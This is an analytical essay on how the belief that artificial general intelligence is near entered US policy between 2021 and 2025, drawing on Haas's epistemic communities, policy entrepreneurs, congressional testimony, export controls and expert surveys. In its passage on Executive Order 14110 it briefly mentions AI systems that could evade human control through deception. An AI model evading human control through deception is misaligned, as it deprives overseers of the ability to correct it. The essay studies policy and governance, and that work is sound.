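# How the belief that AGI is near reached Washington: epistemic communities, policy entrepreneurs, policy windows and advocacy coalitions

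## The belief that AGI is near and how it reached Washington

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Until about 2022, few people outside the AI laboratories and a small research community around them thought it might arrive within a few years. By March 2025, a commission that advises Congress had called for a national programme to build it, and Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, was telling journalists and policymakers to prepare for it.

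Political scientists have several theories of how such beliefs enter government, but few studies apply them to beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Peter Haas argued that officials facing uncertainty turn to an epistemic community, his term for a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of valid knowledge and a policy aim. Other scholars study policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time, reputation or money to get government to take up a problem or adopt a proposal. In John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, policy changes when someone connects a problem, a proposal and favourable politics during a short policy window. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith's advocacy coalition framework treats policy as a long contest between coalitions whose members share beliefs. Scholars of policy diffusion study how ideas spread from one government or organisation to another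 through learning, competition, imitation or pressure.

These accounts all describe how something spreads, so it matters what spread here. "Belief in AGI" covers several beliefs, and people in Washington adopted some of them years before others.

### AGI and timeline beliefs

Definitions of AGI vary enough to affect estimates of when it might arrive. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the term dates from 1997, when it marked a contrast with the narrow rule-based programs of the day, and companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s. In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, gave senators the company's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Saunders 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Two months later, the congressional commission defined AGI as AI that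 would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did most paid work better than people, but could not match the best mathematicians, would meet OpenAI's definition but not the commission's. The AI Now Institute also points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI financially, as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, told the same Senate hearing that disputes over definitions often derail policy discussions about AGI. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), she argued that lawmakers do not need a perfect definition, because the money and talent going into building AGI are reason enough to act. That seems right for someone deciding whether to prepare, but it is less helpful for anyone tracking a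 belief over four years, since an official who has only changed what they mean by AGI can appear to have changed their mind about when it will arrive.

A timeline belief is a view about when AGI will arrive. People tend to state it as a single year, which hides most of what matters for policy, and it is better put as probabilities over dates. Suppose two officials both give even odds of AGI within ten years:

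| Chance of AGI within | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official A | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Official B | 25% | 50% | 70% |

Officials A and B give the same median date for AGI, but A sees a 5% chance that it arrives within three years and B sees a 25% chance. A hypothetical precaution costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage, but only if AGI arrives within those three years. A expects a benefit of $500 million and turns it down, while B expects $2.5 billion and pays. B also thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is more than thirty years away, if it comes at all, so the official more willing to act now is in one sense also the more sceptical.

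Neither of them has short timelines, the view that AGI will *probably* arrive within a few years of the time of speaking. Toner's case to the Senate did not depend on that view. She said she did not know how long there was to prepare, and argued that human-level AI in the next decade or two was a real enough possibility to justify acting now.

The AI Now Institute cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of nearly five hundred researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The result counts against the argument most people in the laboratories were making. But it doesn't show when the researchers expected AGI, because one who expected somebody to find a better method the following year could have given the same answer.

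### Catastrophe, lasting advantage and the race with China

Three other beliefs often go together with the timeline belief, and people who discuss AGI policy tend to run them together.

One belief is that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that the question of whether AGI will transform society at all comes before whether the transformation will be good or bad. In their view, public debate usually skips to the more dramatic question. Another belief is that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage. The last is that the United States is in a race with China.

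None of these follows from a date. Someone can expect AGI in three years and think it will be a pleasant and fairly ordinary technology, or expect it in fifty and think it will be a disaster. Toner took the danger seriously and thought AGI might come within a decade or two, but concluded from her own research that China was far from overtaking the United States. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, but agreed that it would matter a great deal when it came. He also doubted that a six-month lead would become permanent, since competitors had been copying each other's language models almost immediately.

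The policies people draw from short timelines depend on what else they believe. Those who also fear catastrophe will naturally support testing, oversight and perhaps delay, while those who expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage and see China as a rival will naturally want to build faster and keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race narrative, the version of the narrative that became popular in policy circles under Biden joined short timelines to "fast takeoff" (AGI would arrive suddenly) and "decisive strategic advantage" (whoever got there first would keep the lead). Support for chip controls is poor evidence that an official believes AGI is near, though, because someone with no view about AGI could support them on ordinary military grounds.

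### What officials believe, discuss and must do

Here, a change in government can mean a change in what officials believe, what they discuss, or what law or institutions require of them, and each can change without the others.

Belief is the hardest to show. The useful evidence is what people say in private or under oath, what they say after leaving office, and what they do against their own interests, but all of it has problems. A former official may make the story neater than it was, and a witness who wants action has a reason to sound alarmed. A private estimate can also be so vague that two listeners understand it differently, as in a case described below.

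Discussion leaves a better record, in hearing transcripts, commission reports, speeches and memoranda. These documents show that a subject had become acceptable to raise, but not how many people in the room agreed. A body can put AGI at the top of its list even if none of its members has a view about when AGI will arrive.

Requirements are the easiest to find because they are written down. They include statutes, regulations, presidential directives, budget lines and offices with a duty to report. Their text rarely shows why officials adopted them. To credit a rule to belief in short timelines, we need some reason to think officials would not have written it anyway, and they had another obvious motive for most of the rules in this period.

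### The record from 2021 to March 2025

| Date | Event | AGI named? | Arrival date? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March 2021 | Final report of the National Security Commission on AI | "More general" AI, as a research frontier | None in its chapter on the technology |
| 7 October 2022 | Export controls on advanced chips | No | No |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – | – |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause | In passing | No |
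| 16 May 2023 | Senate hearing with Sam Altman | Yes | Altman unsure |
| 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | No | No |
| 25 July 2023 | Second Senate hearing | Human-level AI | A few years to decades |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | No | No |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate hearing with Toner and Saunders | Yes | From 1–3 years to 20 |
| 24 October 2024 | National security memorandum on AI | Not in its statement of policy | None there |
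| 19 November 2024 | Commission calls for an AGI programme | Yes | No |
| 4 March 2025 | Ezra Klein interviews Ben Buchanan | Yes | Two to three years |

The events in which people named AGI and predicted when it would arrive were all testimony or journalism. The binding documents neither mentioned AGI nor gave a date for it, at least in their stated reasons. The one official body that listed AGI first among its recommendations gave no date.

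Official worry about a race with China came first, and it did not depend on AGI being close. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on AI in a 2018 defence bill, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chair. In 2021 the commissioners voted unanimously to submit their final report (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021), which said that "we must win the AI competition" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). They were cautious about the technology itself. In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context* (NSCAI), they wrote that forecasting AI is difficult and that they saw no slowdown coming. They listed more general AI as one research frontier among others, such as edge computing (running AI on small local devices), and noted that existing systems had narrow competence of a kind fundamentally different from people's.

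It is harder to tell how much concern about AGI influenced the chip controls of October 2022. The Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. Nothing in the rule refers to AGI. But Transformer reports that the Biden administration's containment strategy stemmed partly from concern about AGI and the belief that whoever got there first would dominate. It also cites *WIRED* reporting that traces the controls to a small group of officials, including Buchanan. Concern about AGI may well have motivated those officials, but the same article says key members of the administration became "increasingly concerned" about it only after ChatGPT came out, a month after the controls. The safest reading is that a few of the people behind the controls already took AGI seriously, and that the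 policy had enough support without that concern.

People then drew different conclusions from ChatGPT. Toner said it may have looked like a one-off leap to outsiders. The researchers who built it saw it as one step in years of progress that they expected to continue.

The message that reached the top of government in the spring of 2023 was mostly fear of catastrophe, with no predicted date. The March open letter, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and mentioned AGI only when citing an OpenAI statement about it. The May statement, from the Center for AI Safety, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps toward global governance of AI and said that scientists had called on the world to act.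 Fisher and Severini note that he presented the warning as the view of experts generally, although experts disagreed about both the danger and whether AGI was on the way.

The 2023 Senate hearings touched loosely on timing. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI "may take a long time, I'm not sure", according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a set of excerpts that a listener posted online. He had more to gain from a short estimate than anyone else in the room, but he didn't offer one. In July, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by saying that the word he kept hearing about AI was "scary", and that the science-fiction image of an autonomous device out of control was what held people's attention (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio testified that day that human-level AI might be decades away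 or only a few years. By that summer, senators had therefore heard a short timeline as one end of a wide range.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models, with the threshold set at 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of the models it covered included systems that could evade human control through deception, so the reporting duty recognisably reflected the fear of catastrophe. But a computing threshold works the same way whether AGI is two years away or forty, so officials with very different timelines could all support it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

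Toner's testimony of September 2024 is the best single measure of how far the belief that AGI is near had spread by then. She said the biggest gap between AI insiders and everyone else was over AGI. In public and policy conversations, people often treated it as "either a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy". Inside the companies it was an entirely serious goal, which many of the people involved thought achievable within 10 or 20 years and some within as little as one to three. Saunders, at the same hearing, gave three years as his earliest estimate, as reported in The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*.

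This is one witness's impression, and Toner wanted Congress to act, so she had some reason to stress the gap. But she was well placed to see both sides of it, having spent five years in the leadership of a Washington research centre and two and a half on OpenAI's board. Telling the senators that policymakers had caught on would also have been easier and more flattering to them. She proposed transparency rules, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and better measurement of AI progress. These proposals suited listeners who were not yet persuaded, since, in her view, they would also help with the problems of existing systems.

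Five weeks later the White House issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the 2023 order had called for. The memorandum said that no one can predict technological change with certainty, but that the drivers of recent progress "show little sign of abating". It listed these as better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing industry investment and larger sets of training data, and said that AI under the current paradigm may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose. People with short timelines make nearly the same argument, but the memorandum did not go on to conclude that AGI is near. The accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), said that frontier AI would affect national security "in the near future", which does not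 imply that AGI is coming.

The memorandum also imposed duties on agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, the government's main point of contact for testing advanced models before release, including for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the systems' own autonomy. Testing stayed voluntary for companies. The drafters may have believed that AGI was near and chosen language that colleagues who didn't believe it could accept, but the text is equally consistent with the drafters simply having extended a trend.

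On 19 November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that advises Congress, went much further in its language. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners asked for broad multiyear authority to contract with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, so that the project would receive national priority.

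The recommendation brought AGI into official discussion through a commission on China, two months after Toner told senators that policy circles often treated AGI as fantasy. This was possible partly because she had described a common view, not a universal one, and the commission had only twelve members. Probably more important, the recommendation did not depend on believing that AGI was near. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) the following February that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. Someone could accept these judgements about China and the value of being first while thinking AGI was twenty years away, although the call for urgency would then make less sense. The unanimous vote is also weaker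 evidence than it seems, because it covered the whole report with its 32 recommendations, and the chairman, Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, attributed it to bipartisan consensus on China policy.

On 4 March 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein published an interview with Buchanan under the title "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein reported that person after person, from AI laboratories and from government, had been telling him that AGI was about to happen. He said they had previously expected it in five to 15 years and now expected it in two or three.

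This is limited evidence that expert opinion moved, though people have cited it as proof. Klein's sources had sought him out to say this, so they weren't a representative sample of AI researchers or officials. Some of the shortening may also be due to the passage of time. "Five to 15 years" in 2022 meant 2027 to 2037, and "two or three years" in March 2025 meant 2027 or 2028, the early end of the old range. Someone who said both may have moved from the middle of their range to its near edge, which is a real change but a smaller one than the two phrases suggest.

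Buchanan was more guarded than the title suggested. He defined AGI as a system "capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do", and said he did not know that quite such a system would appear in the next four years or so, though he expected something like it. Later he called for "intellectual humility". Marcus took this as a gentle rebuke to Klein's certainty about the date and congratulated Buchanan for it. Klein then wrote to Marcus suggesting that Buchanan had meant uncertainty about what to *do*, and Marcus conceded that Klein might be right. Since the two disagreed about what Buchanan was unsure of even after a long public interview in which he spoke willingly, claims about what less talkative officials privately believed in 2022 or 2023 deserve less confidence.

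Marcus is a useful witness that the belief had reached senior people because he thought it was wrong. He called it absurd to pretend that the idea of imminent AGI was not "getting play in high places", and named Buchanan as an example. It is less clear how widely the belief had spread below that level. Ten days after the interview, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) wrote in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, and had been trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen to take that possibility more seriously. He would not have needed to do so if the government had already known, as the interview's title claimed.

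## Expert communities and official uncertainty

In July 2023, Bengio told senators that human-level AI might be decades away or only a few years away. A senator could not narrow that range alone, and few people in Congress could have judged the arguments for either end of it. They could ask someone who seemed to know, but the answer would depend heavily on whom they asked.

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, built a theory around situations in which officials don't understand a problem well enough to know which policies would work, or even what their own interests are. In one case in the issue, governments had to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer, which is invisible and seven to fifteen miles overhead. Officials often don't notice how little they understand, so it can take a crisis to make them seek help. The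 specialists they find give them an interpretation of the problem, which covers its causes, its links to other problems and the probable results of each course of action. Some specialists tell officials directly what their interests are, and in other cases officials infer them from the interpretation. If officials then delegate work to the specialists and give them posts, the interpretation can outlast the crisis.

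Officials can also consult experts for political reasons. Some want support for a policy they have already chosen, or somebody to blame if it fails. Haas thought that experts consulted for these reasons could still lead officials to policies they had not planned, partly by ruling out options as unworkable before anyone voted on them.

Haas specified that the information officials need from an expert community consists of descriptions of physical or social processes and the likely consequences of acting on them. He expressly excluded guesses about the probability of discrete events. A bare timeline belief is such a guess, because someone who gives a 25% chance of AGI within three years has put a number on an event without describing any process. Haas's theory therefore applies to the reasons people give for the number, such as why more computing power should produce more general AI, and much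 less to the number itself.

He also doubted that officials would do much with probabilities. Citing the philosopher Jon Elster, he wrote that decision makers can usually list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. When they do get figures, they may use them to justify waiting until the problem is somebody else's responsibility. An official could easily use a 5% chance of AGI within three years in this way.

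### What makes a group an epistemic community

In Haas's definition, members of an epistemic community share four things. They share values, which give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how different policies would affect it. They also share notions of validity, which are their own standards for deciding what counts as knowledge in the field. Finally, they share a policy enterprise, a set of practices aimed at the problem, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off.

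Other groups in politics have some of these but not all:

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed knowledge | Common policy aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Discipline or profession | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | No | No |

In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians can be an epistemic community within it because they share views about what governments should do and work on projects based on those views. In the international dispute over whaling, the scientists who studied whales were an epistemic community, the industry's managers were an interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition.

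Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Most scholars who use the term don't check whether a group meets this demanding standard. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works citing Haas's essay, but few identified a community by its four elements. Most used the term as a metaphor for any experts who give policy advice.

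### Arms control experts and the 1972 treaty

The closest precedent for AGI is nuclear arms control, which also concerned a danger that nobody had lived through. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, to the ideas of a group of American experts.

The group included physicists who had advised the government on weapons, and strategists from universities and from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Air Force. One of them was the economist Thomas Schelling, who published *Strategy and Arms Control* with Morton Halperin in 1961. Until then, most people who wanted to reduce the nuclear danger had focused on disarmament. Schelling and the others argued that two hostile states could make war less likely while keeping their arsenals, provided neither had a reason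 to strike first.

They therefore concluded that missile defences could make two rival countries less safe, even though each would build them for protection. A country with good defences might hope to destroy most of its enemy's missiles in a first strike and shoot down the few fired in retaliation. Its enemy, seeing this, would build more missiles to be sure that some got through.

The idea reached government because several of the experts worked there or advised people who did. President Kennedy chose Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer from these circles, as his science adviser. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, came to accept the case against missile defences and presented it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin rejected it because he thought defensive weapons were obviously harmless. In 1972 his government signed a treaty based on the American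 argument.

In Adler's account, the American government selected the experts' ideas as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. He compares the process to evolution because new ideas appear, politicians select some of them, and the selected ideas spread. He adds that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so they had to form their expectations from causal theories and abstract models, which gave the people who could build those models unusual influence.

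Officials thinking about AGI are in a similar position, but nobody had to persuade McNamara that nuclear weapons existed or guess when they would arrive. The arms control experts explained what would probably happen if the government built a particular system, which is the kind of information Haas had in mind. People with short timelines had to establish that AGI was coming before officials would listen to them about anything else.

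Effective altruism, a movement that grew out of Oxford in the 2010s and began by applying philosophical reasoning to charity, has supplied many of the people who work on AI risk. A post on the movement's online forum, *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, recommends Adler's article and says that the scientists and strategists in it resembled the effective altruism community in many ways. It presents their story as evidence that experts can greatly influence powerful institutions through strategic action. The person who posted it had already drawn on Adler for lessons about governing military AI. This is only one post, but it means that at least one reader was using the theory as advice on how to gain influence, which would make a later match between the theory and events slightly less surprising.

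### Cohesion as a source of influence

Haas's definition identifies which groups count as epistemic communities, but it doesn't explain why some of them succeed in shaping policy and others don't. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) argued that these communities vary in strength mainly because some are more internally cohesive than others. When experts agree, she wrote, officials tend to see their advice as more legitimate, because it appears to come from a reasoned consensus among those best placed to know.

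She proposed measuring cohesion by how a community selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. A community need not be strong on every measure. Her best examples come from the European Union, where national ambassadors have instructions from their capitals and strong incentives to bargain hard, but tend to persuade their own governments to accept common action. Senior military officers whose governments have ordered them to break a consensus often stay away from the meeting and send deputies to read out the instructions.

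Cross also thought that scholars had overemphasised crises. Uncertainty is normal in international politics, so expert communities are at work most of the time, and one may need to establish itself before a crisis to be consulted during it. Cross's argument fits AI fairly well. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 that led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI with over 8,000 signatures. Several thousand AI researchers signed a set of principles produced at another conference, in Asilomar, California, in 2017. The organisers had therefore built much of their network more than five years before ChatGPT.

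Still, Cross presented cohesion as a hypothesis for others to test. The ambassadors and officers she studied already worked inside the institutions they influenced, so nobody questioned whether they belonged there. When a group starts outside government, what makes it cohesive may also make its expertise harder for others to recognise. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes this point about researchers who worry about existential risk from AI, arguing that by building their own intellectual ecosystem they escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

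### People with short timelines and the four elements

None of the published studies discussed here applies Haas's definition to people with short timelines as a group, so what follows is an inference from its four elements and the record. People with short timelines include laboratory executives, investors and some officials. They overlap with the AI safety community, people who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, but many people belong to only one of the two groups.

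**Values.** People who expect AGI soon do not share the same values. Some expect disaster and others expect abundance, and they often accuse each other of bad faith. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides the pessimists into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists, such as chief executives who would profit from regulation that kept out competitors. They also report that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 over his fears about the technology, thinks optimists and pessimists differ mainly in temperament. He attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Values are much more widely shared in the AI safety community, since concern for humanity's long-term survival brought many of its members together.

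People with short timelines have more in common in their causal beliefs. Most of those in the laboratories think that larger models, more data and better algorithms have driven progress and will continue to do so. This belief has implications for policy because, if computing power drives progress, governments can slow or speed progress by controlling chips. But it explains why models improve better than it explains when AGI will arrive. Predicting AGI by 2027 also requires a judgment about how much improvement is needed, and there is no accepted theory of that, so people who agree completely about the trend can disagree by decades about the date.

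**Tests of validity** are a strong point for the AI safety community. Since the early 2000s, its members have built institutions for deciding which arguments are good. They publish their work on web forums, often without going through a journal, and criticise each other's work there. They also make forecasts as explicit probabilities, write technical research papers and run prize competitions. Newcomers learn the standards by reading the forums or taking the community's career advice.

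The AI safety community meets this part of the definition even though it judges its own work, because Haas required only standards internal to the group. He doubted that outsiders would always be able to evaluate those standards. His father, Ernst Haas, who used the term "epistemic community" before him, had wanted tests of reality that people outside the community would also accept. Meeting the definition does not settle whether officials should trust the community's results, and Haas was clear that expert consensus need not be true.

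Forecasting only partly answers the objection in the case of AGI, though it seems the best answer because events eventually show who was right. A forecaster can build a good record on questions that resolve within a year, such as the top score on a benchmark, without being good at predicting an event that happens once. Haas's rule about withdrawing when the evidence turns is also hard to apply. If three years pass without AGI, that doesn't prove wrong someone who gave it a 25% chance. Good forecasters revise their numbers as evidence comes in and keep giving advice, which outsiders can find hard to distinguish from an interest group changing its story.

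People with short timelines clearly lack a shared policy enterprise. Some of them supported the 2023 pause letter, while others were training the next model. Many people in the AI safety community would regard the congressional commission's plan to race to AGI as close to the worst available policy. Members of that community agree with each other more than people with short timelines do in general, mainly on testing and oversight, but they disagree about pauses and about whether to work inside the laboratories.

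On this reading, people with short timelines are not an epistemic community, though the AI safety community comes fairly close to being one. Its members agree about the danger but need not agree about when AGI will arrive, so someone who expects it in 2050 can belong. Haas's theory should therefore explain how fear of catastrophe reached officials better than it explains how they came to think AGI was near. The extinction warnings of 2023, which gave no dates, fit that pattern.

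### Technical knowledge and views of history

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, doubt that the people officials consulted were experts on the question at hand, as the account so far assumes. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AGI is near and will change society profoundly, and a more varied group of sceptics. Some transformationalists treat the change as inevitable and others only as likely. In their view, the two sides differ mainly over whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and what path technology follows in the long run, and expertise in training neural networks does not settle these questions.

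They support this with a history of the idea of the Singularity, a point at which technological progress becomes so fast that human affairs can't continue as before. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that the Singularity was inevitable, and that the technical process behind it could not yet be predicted and was "not important".

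Vinge's remark makes it awkward to treat this tradition as an epistemic community, since Haas requires shared beliefs about how the predicted outcome comes about. Vinge did later explain how it would happen, citing accelerating progress, an "intelligence explosion" in which intelligent machines bring about still more intelligent ones, and people's desire to get ahead of their competitors. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added a more careful version of the trend, arguing that any single technology levels off but gives way to a steeper successor, so the overall curve keeps rising. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more modest and said that the conclusion depends on whether current trends continue and whether superintelligence is feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain.

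Fisher and Severini are persuasive about the longer-term claims. Whether AGI would transform society is partly a question about history, and a historian or an economist may have as much to contribute as an engineer. It is less clear that their objection works against short timelines. They accept that questions about resource limits, computational plateaus and whether current methods can keep scaling are technical, and that the public has reason to defer to experts on them. A three-year forecast depends much more on these questions than a fifty-year one does. Tracing the idea back to Vinge or Kurzweil doesn't settle the matter either, because a researcher in 2025 could reach a short timeline from measurements of recent models without having read them.

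They also argue that officials who believe AGI is coming have a reason to get there first, and that their efforts to do so make its arrival more likely. An expert who persuades a government that AGI is near may therefore affect whether the forecast comes true, unlike a weather forecaster, whose predictions don't change the weather.

### How far the experts disagree

Haas thought experts had less influence when they were divided. He wrote that politics tends to settle an issue more than technical merit does when the evidence is ambiguous and specialists split into factions.

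Experts were very divided on when AGI would arrive. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey the year before, the 50% date was 2060. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines could fully take over every occupation, and those answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

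Because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the two dates, 2047 and 2116, ought to be close, but they are 69 years apart. Respondents apparently had no settled picture of what they were predicting. An official looking for an expert view could have accurately quoted 2027, 2047 or 2116 from the same survey. The size of the one-year shift also suggests that many researchers did not hold their earlier views very firmly.

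Experts still disagreed in 2025. Most researchers in the survey that the AI Now Institute cites doubted that the laboratories' approach would lead to AGI, regardless of when they expected it to arrive, while Klein's sources were confident that AGI was close. The survey predates the advances of 2026, and some of the sceptics have presumably changed their minds since. But it shows that Buchanan and others could not honestly have told officials in early 2025 that the field agreed.

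Haas has a good reply to the claim that this rules out an epistemic community. His definition requires consensus within the community, not across the discipline, so Keynesians could be one even while other economists thought them wrong. Cross says that a whole profession can never be an epistemic community, and that one profession can produce rival communities. Adler goes further, describing an arms control community made up of several factions with common ground against shared opponents.

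The reply works, but if agreement defines the group, anyone who comes to disagree has left it, so the group has a consensus by definition. An official facing rival communities also can't choose between them on expertise alone, because each has experts. Dunlop gives an extreme case from South Africa, where Jeremy Youde identified a "counter-epistemic community" whose account of AIDS and recommendations differed radically from those of the established community. In her own studies of growth hormones in farming, she found that American and European experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and that each side's interpretation was used to justify its government's policy.

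The wider group of people with short timelines doesn't fit Adler's looser version of the concept either. The arms control factions could work together because they broadly wanted the same kind of agreement. People who agree that AGI is two years away but disagree about whether to speed up or stop share very little beyond their disagreement with the sceptics.

### Three assessments of AI experts' influence

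Three writers have considered directly how much influence AI experts have, and they reach different conclusions, partly because they mean different groups.

Belfield gives the most favourable assessment of AI researchers as an epistemic community. He surveyed activism by AI researchers and technology workers from 2013 to 2019 and analysed it in terms of epistemic communities and workers' bargaining power. For the epistemic community analysis, he used conditions that Cross had compiled from earlier research: the issue is uncertain and prominent, and the experts have access to decision makers, can point to respected data, act early, and are more cohesive than their rivals. He judged that AI researchers largely met these conditions, and credited their successes to a coherent culture and to companies' need for scarce talent.

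Bargaining power explains some of Belfield's best examples without any theory of expertise. Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract in 2018 after 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. When fifty researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean university over suspected work on autonomous weapons, the university soon said that it would do no such work. Threats to leave can change an employer's decisions, but they don't persuade senators that AGI is near. The community Belfield studied was also much broader than the one at issue here, and he did not examine when its members expected AGI. He foresaw that AI would become more political and that the experts' window of influence might shrink, though he thought new capabilities, such as those of language models, could keep creating further problems for policymakers.

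By 2024 the evidence was more mixed. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) is an opinion essay by a law professor that uses no formal method and does not apply Haas's definition. Frazier took a section on AI risks in a bipartisan Senate roadmap as a sign of the AI safety community's political relevance, but noted that the pause letter had not slowed the companies down. He expected the community to last but did not predict how much influence it would eventually have.

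Frazier's most useful observation was that the community was hard to dismiss because it was so varied, with members from many countries and professions, including some who stood to lose from regulation. Cross, by contrast, would expect that variety to weaken it. Both may be right if variety helps a warning get heard and cohesion helps a particular proposal get adopted. The 2023 extinction statement fits this explanation, since its signatories agreed on one sentence without having to agree on what to do about the risk.

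Kalish's thesis, *Existential Risk* (2025), comes closest of the three to testing Haas's theory. Kalish compares the United States and China between 2015 and 2024 to explain why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence over policy in either country. The thesis concludes that the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community, but that great-power rivalry sidelined it. In Washington, early openness to safety regulation under Biden gave way to political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and renewed interest in deploying AI for strategic advantage. In China, the state supported AI ethics principles and gave experts institutional roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

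Kalish measures influence by safety policy, and by that measure the experts mostly failed. But the belief that AGI is near seems to have gained influence in the same period, since the commission called for its AGI programme just as the safety agenda was losing ground. Haas tended to treat an expert community's causal account and its policy advice as a package, but officials could accept one without the other. An official could accept AI researchers' view that the technology might soon be extraordinarily powerful, ignore their advice to be careful with it, and conclude that the United States should build it first.

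## Policy entrepreneurs, funding and staff placements

An expert community can agree about a danger for years without changing what any official does. Somebody has to take the argument to a particular office, explain why it matters to that office's work, and come back if the first meeting produces no result. Kingdon popularised the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who do this.

Policy entrepreneurs can work inside or outside government, in elected office, an interest group or a research organisation. Kingdon, quoted in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (Mintrom, 2019), thought their defining characteristic was a willingness to invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return". The return may be the policy itself or a better job.

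Mintrom reviews the research since Kingdon and finds five common strategies. Policy entrepreneurs frame problems, build networks, work with existing coalitions, lead by example, and use a success in one place to argue for the same change elsewhere. His example of coalition work is Robert Klein, a Californian who had made a fortune in state-funded housing. In 2002 California explicitly allowed stem cell research on human embryos but provided no new money for it. Klein led the campaign for a ballot measure to fund the research, and voters approved the measure in 2004. During the campaign he told voters about his son's diabetes. He also brought together groups that were already active, and universities that stood to gain helped draft the measure.

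Leading by example means showing that a proposal works before asking a government to adopt it. Foundations have paid for pilot schemes in school vouchers and health insurance, and a successful pilot can make legislators worry more about doing nothing than about acting. Advocates of safety testing can similarly demonstrate their proposal by testing a model. Nobody can run a pilot of AGI's arrival, though, so people trying to convince others that AGI is near lack this standard tool. The closest substitute is a new model that does something most people thought was years away, but companies decide when to release one.

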